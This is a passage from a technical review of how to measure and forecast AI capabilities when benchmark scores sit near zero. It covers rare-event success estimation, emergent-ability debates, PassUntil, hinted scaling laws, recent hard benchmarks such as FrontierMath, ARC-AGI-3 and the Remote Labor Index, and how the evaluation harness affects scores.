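| Partial credit | A few attempts | Does not estimate a success rate | None |
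| Milestones | About 100 attempts per milestone, plus preparation | Usually too low | 3 in 100 |
| Expert help | An expert reads up to 16 options at every step | Far too low | 3 in 100 |
| Weighted ensembles | About half as many samples as ordinary sampling, at best | None | 1 in 100,000 |
| Importance sampling | Under 1/800 of the computing on simple events | None in principle, but can miss some routes to the event | 1 in a billion |

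The methods that reach the lowest rates have worked only on short pieces of text, and the milestone method's only test on agent tasks included just one task with a success rate below 25%. An evaluator who needs a rate for a long agent task should therefore make as many complete attempts as possible and, if none succeed, report the exact upper limit instead of zero. The evaluator could also use those attempts for PassUntil, a method that repeats a task until the first pass. A milestone estimate is worth adding, but it can't show that a dangerous ability is absent, because when it is wrong, it usually underestimates the success rate. Even complete attempts can't measure a rate of 0.1% if the grader wrongly accepts one failure in 1,000, since about half the passes would then be false.

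## Is there steady progress beneath a score of zero?

A small model may fail every task in a benchmark on which a larger model of the same design does well. A chart of scores against model size then stays at zero before suddenly rising. The small models' success rates may have been increasing with size all along, but at levels too low for the benchmark to detect, or the small models may have lacked the ability completely. Only in the first case could better measurement have given developers warning of the rise.

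### Jumps that come from the scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Wei also compiled a list of 137 examples. Safety researchers worried that a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning. Emergence was also puzzling because a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as models grow.

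Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that all-or-nothing scoring produces many of these jumps. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a 10-token answer counts as right only if every token is right. If errors are independent, as with the 200-entry ledger, a model that gets each token right with probability p gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

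| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact answers | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% | almost 0% |

Each improvement removes two wrong tokens per answer, but the first raises the share of exact answers by 3 percentage points and the second raises it by 32. On a test of 100 questions, the first model would probably seem unable to do the task at all.

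Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When the answers were long, exact accuracy jumped at the largest size. The jump disappeared when the researchers scored the same outputs by how many token changes each needed to be correct. It also disappeared when they kept exact scoring but asked many more questions, because even the smallest models were occasionally right.

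Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. This is weak evidence without knowing how often researchers used those two metrics overall. Their test with image classifiers is more convincing. The classifiers improved smoothly on single images, but seemed to gain an ability suddenly when they had to classify several images correctly to get any credit. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some reported jumps were illusions, but that real ones might exist.

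### PassUntil

The average number of wrong tokens doesn't measure how often a model's code will work, which is what a programmer wants to know. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore still measures exact success, but over many more attempts. Its method, PassUntil, grades each attempt as soon as the model finishes it and stops after r passes. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and gave up after 100,000 attempts, or 10,000 for programming problems.

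If PassUntil stops after r passes and the true pass rate is p, the number of attempts has a mean of r/p and a standard deviation of √(r(1 − p))/p. The relative error is the standard deviation divided by the mean, which is about 1/√r when p is small. Stopping after two passes therefore gives an error of about 71% of the rate, whether the rate is 1% or 0.001%. PassUntil improves on a fixed number of attempts by making fewer attempts on easy tasks. Two passes take an average of four attempts at a 50% pass rate and 2,000 at 0.1%.

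An error of 71% on one task is tolerable if the aim is an average over many tasks, because random errors partly cancel. With 100 tasks of similar difficulty, the error in the average falls to about 7%. But r/K is biased upwards, because a lucky early pass raises the estimate a lot, and averaging does not remove this bias. If the true rate is 0.1%, the average estimate is about 0.7% when r is 1 and 0.2% when r is 2. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead removes the bias but requires at least two passes. The rates that Hu and colleagues list for two programming problems are all multiples of 1/1,600, so they may have made a fixed number of attempts there, which would avoid this bias.

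The researchers trained two series of models, one on computer code and one on a mixture of code and other text. Each series had seven sizes, from about 0.03 billion to 2.4 billion parameters, and the researchers used the six smaller models to forecast the success rate of the largest. They tested the models on the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval, 47 questions about dates, and 41 films to identify from emojis. They had removed nine other films whose titles were common words, such as "it", because models of every size sometimes guessed those by chance.

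For the forecast, they assumed that the success rate depends on the number of parameters N as follows:

success rate = exp(−cN^(−α))

The constants c and α come from fitting the curve to the smaller models. The argument is the same as the one for exact answers, with a per-token loss that falls steadily as models grow. If the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size, a success rate of 0.1% rises to 3% after one such increase, 18% after two and 42% after three.

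Hu and colleagues fitted the curve in two ways, once to the average success rate on each test and once to each task separately.

| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast from separate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Dates, second series | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Films, second series | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

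Fitting a separate curve to each task helps when tasks differ in difficulty. On one HumanEval problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 80% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On another, the three smallest models never passed and the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 0.8%. For problems with too few passes to fit a curve, the researchers estimated the success rate from the model's loss on the correct answer.

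The best-known result is the first forecast, which was off by only 0.05% of the actual rate. That must be partly luck, since measuring a rate so precisely would take about four million passes, more than the total attempts the method allowed. The separate-task forecasts for the other tests were off by 2% to 19%. The extrapolation was also short, because the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.5 times as much training compute.

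Still, there was a trend in the experiment that would not have shown up in an ordinary test. With one attempt at each of the 41 films, even the largest model would have had about a 90% chance of scoring zero on the whole test.

Some trends were harder to extrapolate. If the formula is right, plotting ln(−ln(success rate)) against the logarithm of model size gives a straight line. Hu and colleagues tested eight more tasks that required a model to copy an odd pattern from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, the plot curved because success rates accelerated faster than the formula allows, so a forecast from the smaller models would have been too low. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never passed in 100,000 attempts.

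Compounding over several steps cannot explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step follows the formula at its own speed, the slowest step eventually limits performance on the whole task, and the curve bends in the opposite direction. They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a better one takes over as models grow. Their only evidence is that this idea fits the curves, and each task had just 20 questions.

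### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI had already made a bolder forecast, though it published few details. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's success on HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing. It recorded the predictions before training finished. The formula was:

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = αC^(−k)

C is the amount of computing used in training, and α and k are constants. Averaging logarithms makes improvements at very low rates visible. Suppose a model passes one problem 0.1% of the time and another 50% of the time. Doubling the first rate raises the ordinary average by only 0.05 percentage points, but it raises the average logarithm by 0.35, as much as doubling the second rate would.

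But the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the formula works only for problems that every model has solved at least once. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. It showed a very accurate forecast for the third-easiest group and said that its forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. This is good evidence of a trend beneath low scores, but it doesn't cover the 15 excluded problems, which most resemble a benchmark on which every small model scores zero.

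Later researchers could not extrapolate as far with a similar formula. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, applied it to Pythia, a public family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 256 mathematics problems. The forecasts for school mathematics became reliable only when the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's computing. Replacing the amount of computing in the formula with the probability that a model gave to a worked solution made the fitted constants much more stable, but the forecasts were about as accurate as before.

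### Jumps that survive better measurement

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports jumps in accuracy that all-or-nothing scoring does not explain. On MMLU and another multiple-choice exam, C-Eval, accuracy stayed flat until the models' loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. If the scoring had caused these jumps, continuous measures would have improved before accuracy did. Instead, the probability that the models gave to the correct option followed the same pattern as accuracy, as did the Brier score, which measures the squared error of those probabilities.

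A chart with one training run at each model size can also mislead. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, repeating the training hundreds of times from different random starting points. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that had learned to add the longer numbers and one that had not. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact accuracy with a continuous error score.

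The same split appeared in a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, when researchers partly reset 80 copies of it, each with different random values, and retrained them on a mixture that was 10% MMLU questions. One group of copies scored near zero because it had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. All the copies of a model three times as large scored around 25% or higher.

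The chance that a training run succeeds does rise steadily. An evaluator cannot detect this by sampling one failed model, even 100,000 times. Measuring it requires many training runs, which nobody can afford for the largest models.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such jumps inside Pythia models. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct next token stayed tiny for much of training, then shot up between one saved copy of the model and the next. In the same interval, the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers transferred these attention patterns into the copy saved just before the jump, it could do most of what the later copy could. The timing varied between runs, but larger models learned the patterns earlier on average.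 The saved copies were up to 1,000 training steps apart, so the change may have been gradual between them.

If a model learns thousands of small skills at different times, its average loss can fall smoothly even though it learns each one suddenly. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the overall loss into the losses on groups of similar examples and found abrupt improvements that didn't show in the average.

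### Smooth measures that predict little

A continuous measure can also improve without bringing a model closer to success. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) gives word unscrambling as an example. As models grew, the number of tokens that would have to change to turn their output into the answer fell at first and then levelled off. This number correlated poorly with exact success, understandably, because a model can guess something one letter away from the right word without being able to work out the word.

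Loss has the same weakness. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them. On the others, performance jumped, got worse, fluctuated or showed no trend. The true share of predictable tasks may be higher, because a trend is hard to see when the models are too similar. One reading test showed no trend in one set of models but a clear one in another set with a wider range of losses.

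### Abilities that need different training

Extrapolating from model size also assumes that developers will keep training models the same way. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B 100 test puzzles in an invented programming language. The model failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle, so its average success rate on them was below about 0.02%, with 95% confidence.

The researchers then tried reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Rewarding only complete solutions didn't help, because the model never produced one. Rewarding the model for each test case its program passed raised the partial scores for about 100 training steps, but the share of complete solutions stayed below 0.01%. When they gave partial credit at first and then rewarded only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then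 climbed to nearly 100%.

No one could have predicted this from measurements of the original model, because the result depended on which rewards the researchers chose. Even during training, a forecaster who watched the partial scores level off would have expected the model to keep failing. But the model had practised on 742 similar puzzles, so the experiment shows how quickly it could learn a narrow skill, not that it had gained a general ability.

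### Giving models hints

Recent reviews take a middle position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) argue that the shape of a benchmark curve can't show whether a jump is real, and that researchers should look inside the model for a mechanism that explains the ability. They note that most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have not been examined this way.

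Forecasting has improved. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues gave models increasing amounts of help with each problem, for example by showing them more of a worked solution. With help, models that scored near zero unaided got some answers right, and their accuracy rose smoothly with both the amount of help and model size. The researchers fitted one formula to all these results, then set the help to zero to forecast how a larger model would do alone.

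The most impressive forecast was for Delphi, a family of models trained by the same recipe with different amounts of computing. The smaller models had help from a second model, which could see the solution and influenced each token they wrote. A forecast based on these aided scores, using only models trained with at most a thousandth of the largest model's computing, came within 3 percentage points of the largest model's actual accuracy on school mathematics, 25.9%. A forecast from the same smaller models' unaided scores was 13 points too low. Across three benchmarks, the help reduced the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3.

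These forecasts were more accurate with repeated training runs, as the work of Zhao and colleagues would suggest. The average error for Delphi was 3.3 points with three runs at nearly every size, but 10.2 points with mostly one run per size. The method also needs a worked solution, or a stronger model that can supply one, so it can't be used on problems that nobody has solved.

Hints were also more reliable than loss for comparing weak models. Van Adrichem and colleagues took seven models that all scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on part of Humanity's Last Exam and found their true order from 1,024 attempts at each question. Ranking by loss on the reference solutions had a correlation of −0.05 with that order, no better than chance. One attempt per question with hints ranked the models as well as about six attempts without hints.

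Even the true order of the models depended on the measure. Their ranking by average success rate was almost unrelated to their ranking by the chance of at least one pass in 50 attempts. With models this weak, it may make no sense to ask which is better without saying how many attempts each will get.

### When is there a trend to find?

Scores that stay at zero as models grow hide a measurable trend if small models occasionally succeed and success rates rise with size. This is most likely when an answer has many parts that models are gradually getting better at, as in long arithmetic or short programs. An evaluator can check by sampling more answers until models of several sizes have succeeded. The formula Hu and colleagues used has two constants, so it fits results from any two model sizes perfectly and can only be tested with a third. An even better test is to forecast the success rate of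 a model that already exists, then measure it.

If 100,000 attempts produce no passes, the success rate is probably below 0.003%, and forecasters can extrapolate only from the model's results with hints or from its loss. Results with hints have been the better predictor. Neither helps much if the ability depends on a mechanism that only some training runs learn, or on a training method that developers haven't tried yet. A forecast based on a steady trend therefore can't rule out a later jump.

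Sometimes the trend exists but costs too much to measure. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that a single attempt at one test of hacking ability costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model. At a success rate of 0.1%, the first success would cost $3 million to $5 million on average. PassUntil is practical for short programs and sums, where an attempt costs a fraction of a cent. For long agent tasks, an evaluator will usually have to rely on hints, such as starting the agent partway through a successful run. Van Adrichem and colleagues propose this but have not yet tried it.

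## What happened to benchmarks that began near zero?

If tasks that models almost never solve are good for tracking progress, scores on them should rise from near zero as models improve. Scores on several benchmarks launched since late 2024 have done so, usually within a year. But the gains often came partly from better software, bigger budgets or corrected questions, not only from better models.

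### FrontierMath

The first version of FrontierMath dates from November 2024, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had collected 350 problems in four tiers. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as ranging from undergraduate problems to problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 as research mathematics. Epoch AI says Tier 4 problems can take experts weeks. The model can run programs while it works, and it submits its answer as a short program that returns a number or formula.

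Tier 4 has 50 problems. Two are public, and Epoch AI tests models on the other 48. These are some of the scores as first reported, from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*:

| Model | Problems solved | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 1 | 2% | −3.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 6 | 13% | −1.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 19% | −1.5 |
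| GPT-5.2 Pro (January 2026) | 15 | 31% | −0.8 |

The best score went from almost nothing to nearly a third in about six months. Grok 4's score is probably a little too low, because technical errors affected eight of its 48 attempts. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the limit on how much text models could use per problem tenfold, because they were increasingly reaching it. This may have helped the later models.

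OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. GPT-5.2 Pro solved only five of those 28 (18%), compared with ten of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld (50%), which is the opposite of what we would expect if access had helped.

Faulty problems were a bigger concern. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed that June, or 42% of the original set. These included 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems. If none of those 19 could be solved as written, the highest possible Tier 4 score was about 62%, and GPT-5.2 Pro had already reached half of that maximum when it seemed to have reached less than a third. Scores on the corrected version are not comparable with earlier ones.

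### From grid puzzles to games

The ARC-AGI benchmarks, from the organisation ARC Prize, are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In the first two, the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids changed by a hidden rule and has to apply the rule to a new grid. Making language models bigger barely raised their scores on ARC-AGI-1, which stayed near zero until OpenAI's o1 and o3 learned to reason at length before answering. Models without that ability still did poorly in March 2026. Reasoning models then made rapid progress on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version released in March 2025.

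ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with the median person who completed the same level. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

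By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with one kind of supporting software and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The first, which is the same for every developer's models, carries forward only the notes the model saves. The second also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns. The 37-point gap is far larger than the score of any earlier model mentioned here, so some of those models may also have been losing their reasoning between turns.

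Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could finish the games. Leading models' results were almost binary, in that a model that understood a game generally played it about as efficiently as a person. That would help explain the abrupt rise in scores. But OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models between GPT-5.5 and Astra, so those two models' scores alone don't show how steep the rise was.

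### Freelance projects and professional work

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. Its 240 projects are real freelance jobs, with a median price of $200 and a median working time of 11.5 hours, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with the stone swapped for a different cut. Human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

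The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six of them. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%. In July 2026, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* added GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives Fable 5 a slightly higher 16.1%.)

The agents also worked under better conditions. The spending limit per project rose from $30 to $50 in the July tests, or to $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Each agent could work for up to 24 hours, use more than 30 professional programs, and revise its work after a second agent criticised it. Some of the rise from 2.5% must be due to these changes, but nobody has given the older models the same help to measure how much.

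The reviewers also had to be human. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge that had agreed well with people on earlier models, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human reviewers did. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was a crude, untextured shape. A judge has to open the project in the right software to notice the mismatch, and today's agents are weak at that.

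Success was also no less likely on projects that had taken people longer. A model may finish in minutes coding that would take a person hours, but fail to transcribe a short piece of music. Small errors compounding over many steps therefore explain little of why scores on this benchmark began so low.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, June 2026) covers a wider range of occupations. Its 1,490 tasks come from projects that professionals had already completed. One task is to rebuild a small computer game in a particular program, so that its maps and characters match the original. Scripts check most of the results. The researchers published about a tenth of the tasks, in three tiers of difficulty. On the 38 tasks in the hardest tier, called Last-Exam, four of the main combinations of model and software passed one task and the rest passed none.

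Scores there began to rise within six months. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page lists later results for the same tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first on every tier.

| Tier | Best at launch | Best later | Rise in percentage points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (67 tasks) | 38.1% | 53.7% | 15.6 | 1.9 |
| Full-Spectrum (55 tasks) | 23.6% | 32.7% | 9.1 | 1.6 |
| Last-Exam (38 tasks) | 2.6% | 15.8% | 13.2 | 6.9 |

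Measured in odds, results improved by far the most on the hardest tasks. But the starting figure is a single pass, and a second pass at the start would have halved the multiple to 3.4. Some old models also did better when tested again. In Anthropic's Claude Code software, Fable 5 went from no passes to three and Opus 4.8 from none to one, as did GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex. If the researchers put tasks in the hardest tier partly because these models had failed them, we would expect a small rise on a second try even without any progress.

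Snorkel AI has since archived that set of tasks. On version 1.1, GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 47.5% across all tiers, compared with 38.2% for the best model on the first version. The two versions use different tasks, so the gap does not measure progress.

### Hard tests that did not stay near zero

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025, started low partly because its creators kept questions that models got wrong. They are now hard to compare because some agents can search the web or run programs and others cannot. Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* lists agents with tools separately and reports widespread confusion about which result is the best. A higher score could mean that a model knows more, or only that it could look things up.

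Scores on the second batch of First Proof, in June 2026, were well above zero from the start. A team of mathematicians collected ten research problems from colleagues in many fields and paid experts to grade the proofs over two days at Harvard. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best system solved six or seven. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University built that system around ChatGPT and added a "council" of other models for it to consult when it got stuck. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five without the council. The totals are uncertain because the graders accepted proofs with small, easily repaired flaws, and some answers were borderline.

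Ten problems are too few for a precise score, since six passes give an exact 95% confidence interval of 26% to 88%. But even the lower end is far from zero, so a test can look very hard to experts and still suit current models. The designers could hardly have known this without first trying the problems on models.

### The same two models at both ends of the scale

Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were both tested on SWE-bench Verified, where scores were already high, and on the Remote Labor Index, where scores had started near zero, so their results allow a direct comparison between the two kinds of benchmark. The SWE-bench scores come from a June 2026 leaderboard quoted by Digital Applied (2026).

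| Benchmark | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Rise in percentage points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | 88.6% | 95.0% | 6.4 | 0.89 |
| Remote Labor Index (240 projects) | 8.3% | 15.8% | 7.5 | 0.73 |

The Remote Labor Index, which began near zero, gained slightly more than SWE-bench Verified in percentage points and slightly less in log-odds. Neither difference means much, since the two log-odds gains have standard errors of 0.25 and 0.29. The rise was 3.6 standard errors on SWE-bench Verified and 2.5 on the Remote Labor Index, but SWE-bench Verified would also have given 2.5 with only 240 tasks. The two benchmarks were therefore about equally sensitive per task, as item response theory predicts when tasks are sound and can't be solved by guessing.

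But OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found serious faults in 82 of its 500 tasks. Fable 5 passed 475 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the faulty ones. Opus 4.8 must have passed at least 25. Some of Fable 5's gain may therefore reflect memorised fixes or good guesses about hidden tests instead of better programming. The gain on the Remote Labor Index is easier to interpret, although Fable 5's larger budget complicates the comparison.

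The benchmarks differ more in how much further improvement they can measure. Fable 5 more than halved the failures on SWE-bench Verified, from 57 to 25, so its successors can gain at most five percentage points. On the Remote Labor Index, it nearly doubled the successes, from 20 to 38, which leaves 202 projects for its successors to succeed on.

A longer sequence of models shows how hard it is to date an improvement. Opus 4.7 had scored 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified, so almost all the progress there seems to have come with Fable 5. On *Agents' Last Exam*, the answer depends on which set of runs one uses, although all of them used Claude Code:

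| Model | Runs at launch, all tiers | Later runs, all tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 13.2% | 13.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 15.8% | 27.0% |
| Fable 5 | 22.0% | 25.7% |

In the first set, most of the improvement came with Fable 5. In the second, all of it came with Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 did no better than Opus 4.8. The estimated cost of testing the two models roughly doubled between the sets, so the later runs may have used more computing. Snorkel AI also warns that Anthropic may have served a weaker variant of Fable 5 during testing.

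### Problems that nobody has solved

FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, so it can show whether a model is better than experts. Most benchmarks can't, because they rely on answers that experts wrote. Epoch AI chose problems for which a program can check a proposed solution, even though nobody knows the solution.

An unsolved problem has no published solution for a model to memorize and no answer key that could be wrong, and solving it is a discovery in itself. The problem remains usable after failed attempts, but once a solution is published, later models may have trained on it, so their passes prove little.

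Scores on unsolved problems can fall even as models improve, if evaluators remove each problem once it is solved. Suppose a benchmark has 20 unsolved problems and a model solves the easiest four, scoring 20%. If the evaluator removes those four, the next model faces 16 harder problems. It might solve three and score only 19%, despite being better. A score of zero is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows how difficult the remaining problems are or whether some are impossible. Epoch AI accepts that simple percentages may not suit these problems, and values each problem as a case study.

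AI solved famous open problems in 2026. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, written by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every operation in a broad class on infinite-dimensional spaces must leave some smaller space unchanged, and Claude constructed one that does not. Two days later, OpenAI published papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

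Both answers were negative, which an evaluator could not have known when setting the test. With software that checks formal proofs, an evaluator does not need to know the answer in advance, and so can use far more open problems than just those whose solutions are easy to test.

On a benchmark made of only these two problems, models would have scored zero until December 2026 and then solved both within three days. The benchmark would have given no warning that models were becoming capable of research mathematics, which FrontierMath and First Proof had already shown. Famous successes also don't provide a success rate unless developers report how many other problems their models tried and failed to solve. To measure a rate, an evaluator has to choose the problems beforehand and count the failures, as First Proof did.

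### How scores left the floor

| Benchmark | Launch | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | June 2025 | 2% (Grok 4, July 2025) | 31% (GPT-5.2 Pro, January 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | 2.5% (Manus) | 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.43% (GPT-5.5) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| *Agents' Last Exam*, hardest tier | June 2026 | 2.6% (four combinations) | 15.8% (Opus 5.5, by December 2026) |

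All four benchmarks spent less than a year near zero, but they are not a fair sample. Designers usually choose tasks that seem just out of reach, and few people would use or notice a benchmark that stayed at zero for five years. ARC-AGI-1 shows that scores can stay near zero much longer when progress depends on a new way of building models.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index appeared to accelerate, rising 1.7 percentage points from Manus to Opus 4.6, 4.2 from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, and 7.5 from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. In log-odds, the gains were 0.53, 0.74 and 0.73, which is much closer to steady progress up the S-shaped curve. Scores on Tier 4 of FrontierMath also rose in several steps. Of the four benchmarks, only ARC-AGI-3 seems to have jumped.

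The first few passes were a poor guide to later results. Manus succeeded on six freelance projects and Opus 4.6 on ten, a difference of about one standard error, which was too small to be confident of a trend. Partial scores could also mislead. In the first Claude Code runs on the hardest tier of *Agents' Last Exam*, Opus 4.7 earned 10.0% partial credit and Fable 5 earned 5.2%, but in the later Claude Code runs Fable 5 passed three tasks and Opus 4.7 passed none.

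Reviewers for the Remote Labor Index also compared different agents' work directly, which gave better warning of progress than the success rate did. Scale Labs found that newer models consistently ranked above older ones while nearly all their projects were still failing. But the rankings didn't show how soon clients would accept the work.

On FrontierMath Tier 4, the number of problems that at least one model had solved predicted the next record score better than the previous record did, and the list of those problems showed which ones were likely to be solved next. Before GPT-5.2 Pro's record run, the best single model had solved nine problems, but all the models together had solved 13. GPT-5.2 Pro then solved 15, including 11 of those 13 and only four of the other 35.

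## When does a near-zero score mislead?

GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, yet it scored only 7.8% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. A score that low may mean that the model lacks an ability, that the test prevented the model from using it, or that the tasks are faulty. A near-zero score can also be too high, because if the grader occasionally accepts bad work, false passes may outnumber real ones.

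### When the software forgets

OpenAI suspected that the test was the problem and read records of the model's attempts. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness, the software that shows the model each turn and carries out its moves, deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

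OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old turns instead of losing them. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found an even larger difference with GPT-6 Astra. At the "low" reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with one that preserved its reasoning. With reasoning off, Astra scored 35.2% with the standard harness, perhaps because it then put more of its thinking into the notes that the harness kept.

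Lencevicius (2026) tested the effect of lost information directly in *When the harness decides success*. Models worked through short invented episodes in which they saw a fact early on and later had to pick it out from ten options. With the full history, Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded in all 200 episodes. When the harness dropped old turns, the model succeeded in none. When the harness dropped old turns but the model could look the fact up again, it succeeded in all 200. The model scored zero because the fact was missing, even though it had the ability to do the task.

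When scores are near zero, a difference in how often models guess can look like a difference in ability. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna scored 7.5% in the condition where Haiku scored zero, but its memory was no better. It usually guessed, and a guess is correct about one time in ten, while Haiku never chose an option.

Lencevicius also ran Gemini 3.8 Flash with different harnesses on four ARC-AGI-3 games. Each score is an average over the four games, on a scale from 0 to 100.

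| What happens to old turns | Invites the model to take notes | Keeps private reasoning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarised | No | Yes | 71.8 |

The full 63-point gap is convincing for these games, although Lencevicius chose them partly because earlier runs had shown a large gap. The smaller steps are much less certain because each score counts only one run per game. On one game, two runs with the same harness scored 58 and 18.

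Setups also affect scores in the middle of the scale. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs, with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. The odds of success were about 1.5 times higher with Claude Code. The same increase in odds would raise a 1% score only to 1.5%. When a change of setup raises a score from 9 to 72, the old setup probably lacked something most of the tasks required.

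### Budgets, refusals and clerical failures

Tight token or time limits can also lower a score. In some of Lencevicius's runs, Gemini spent all 8,192 tokens allowed for a summary on reasoning and returned an empty one, which eventually ended the game. Two of the four counted runs with the standard harness hit a 12-hour time limit. In the slowest run, the model took almost three minutes to answer a typical request, so a slow connection or a busy server may have lowered its score.

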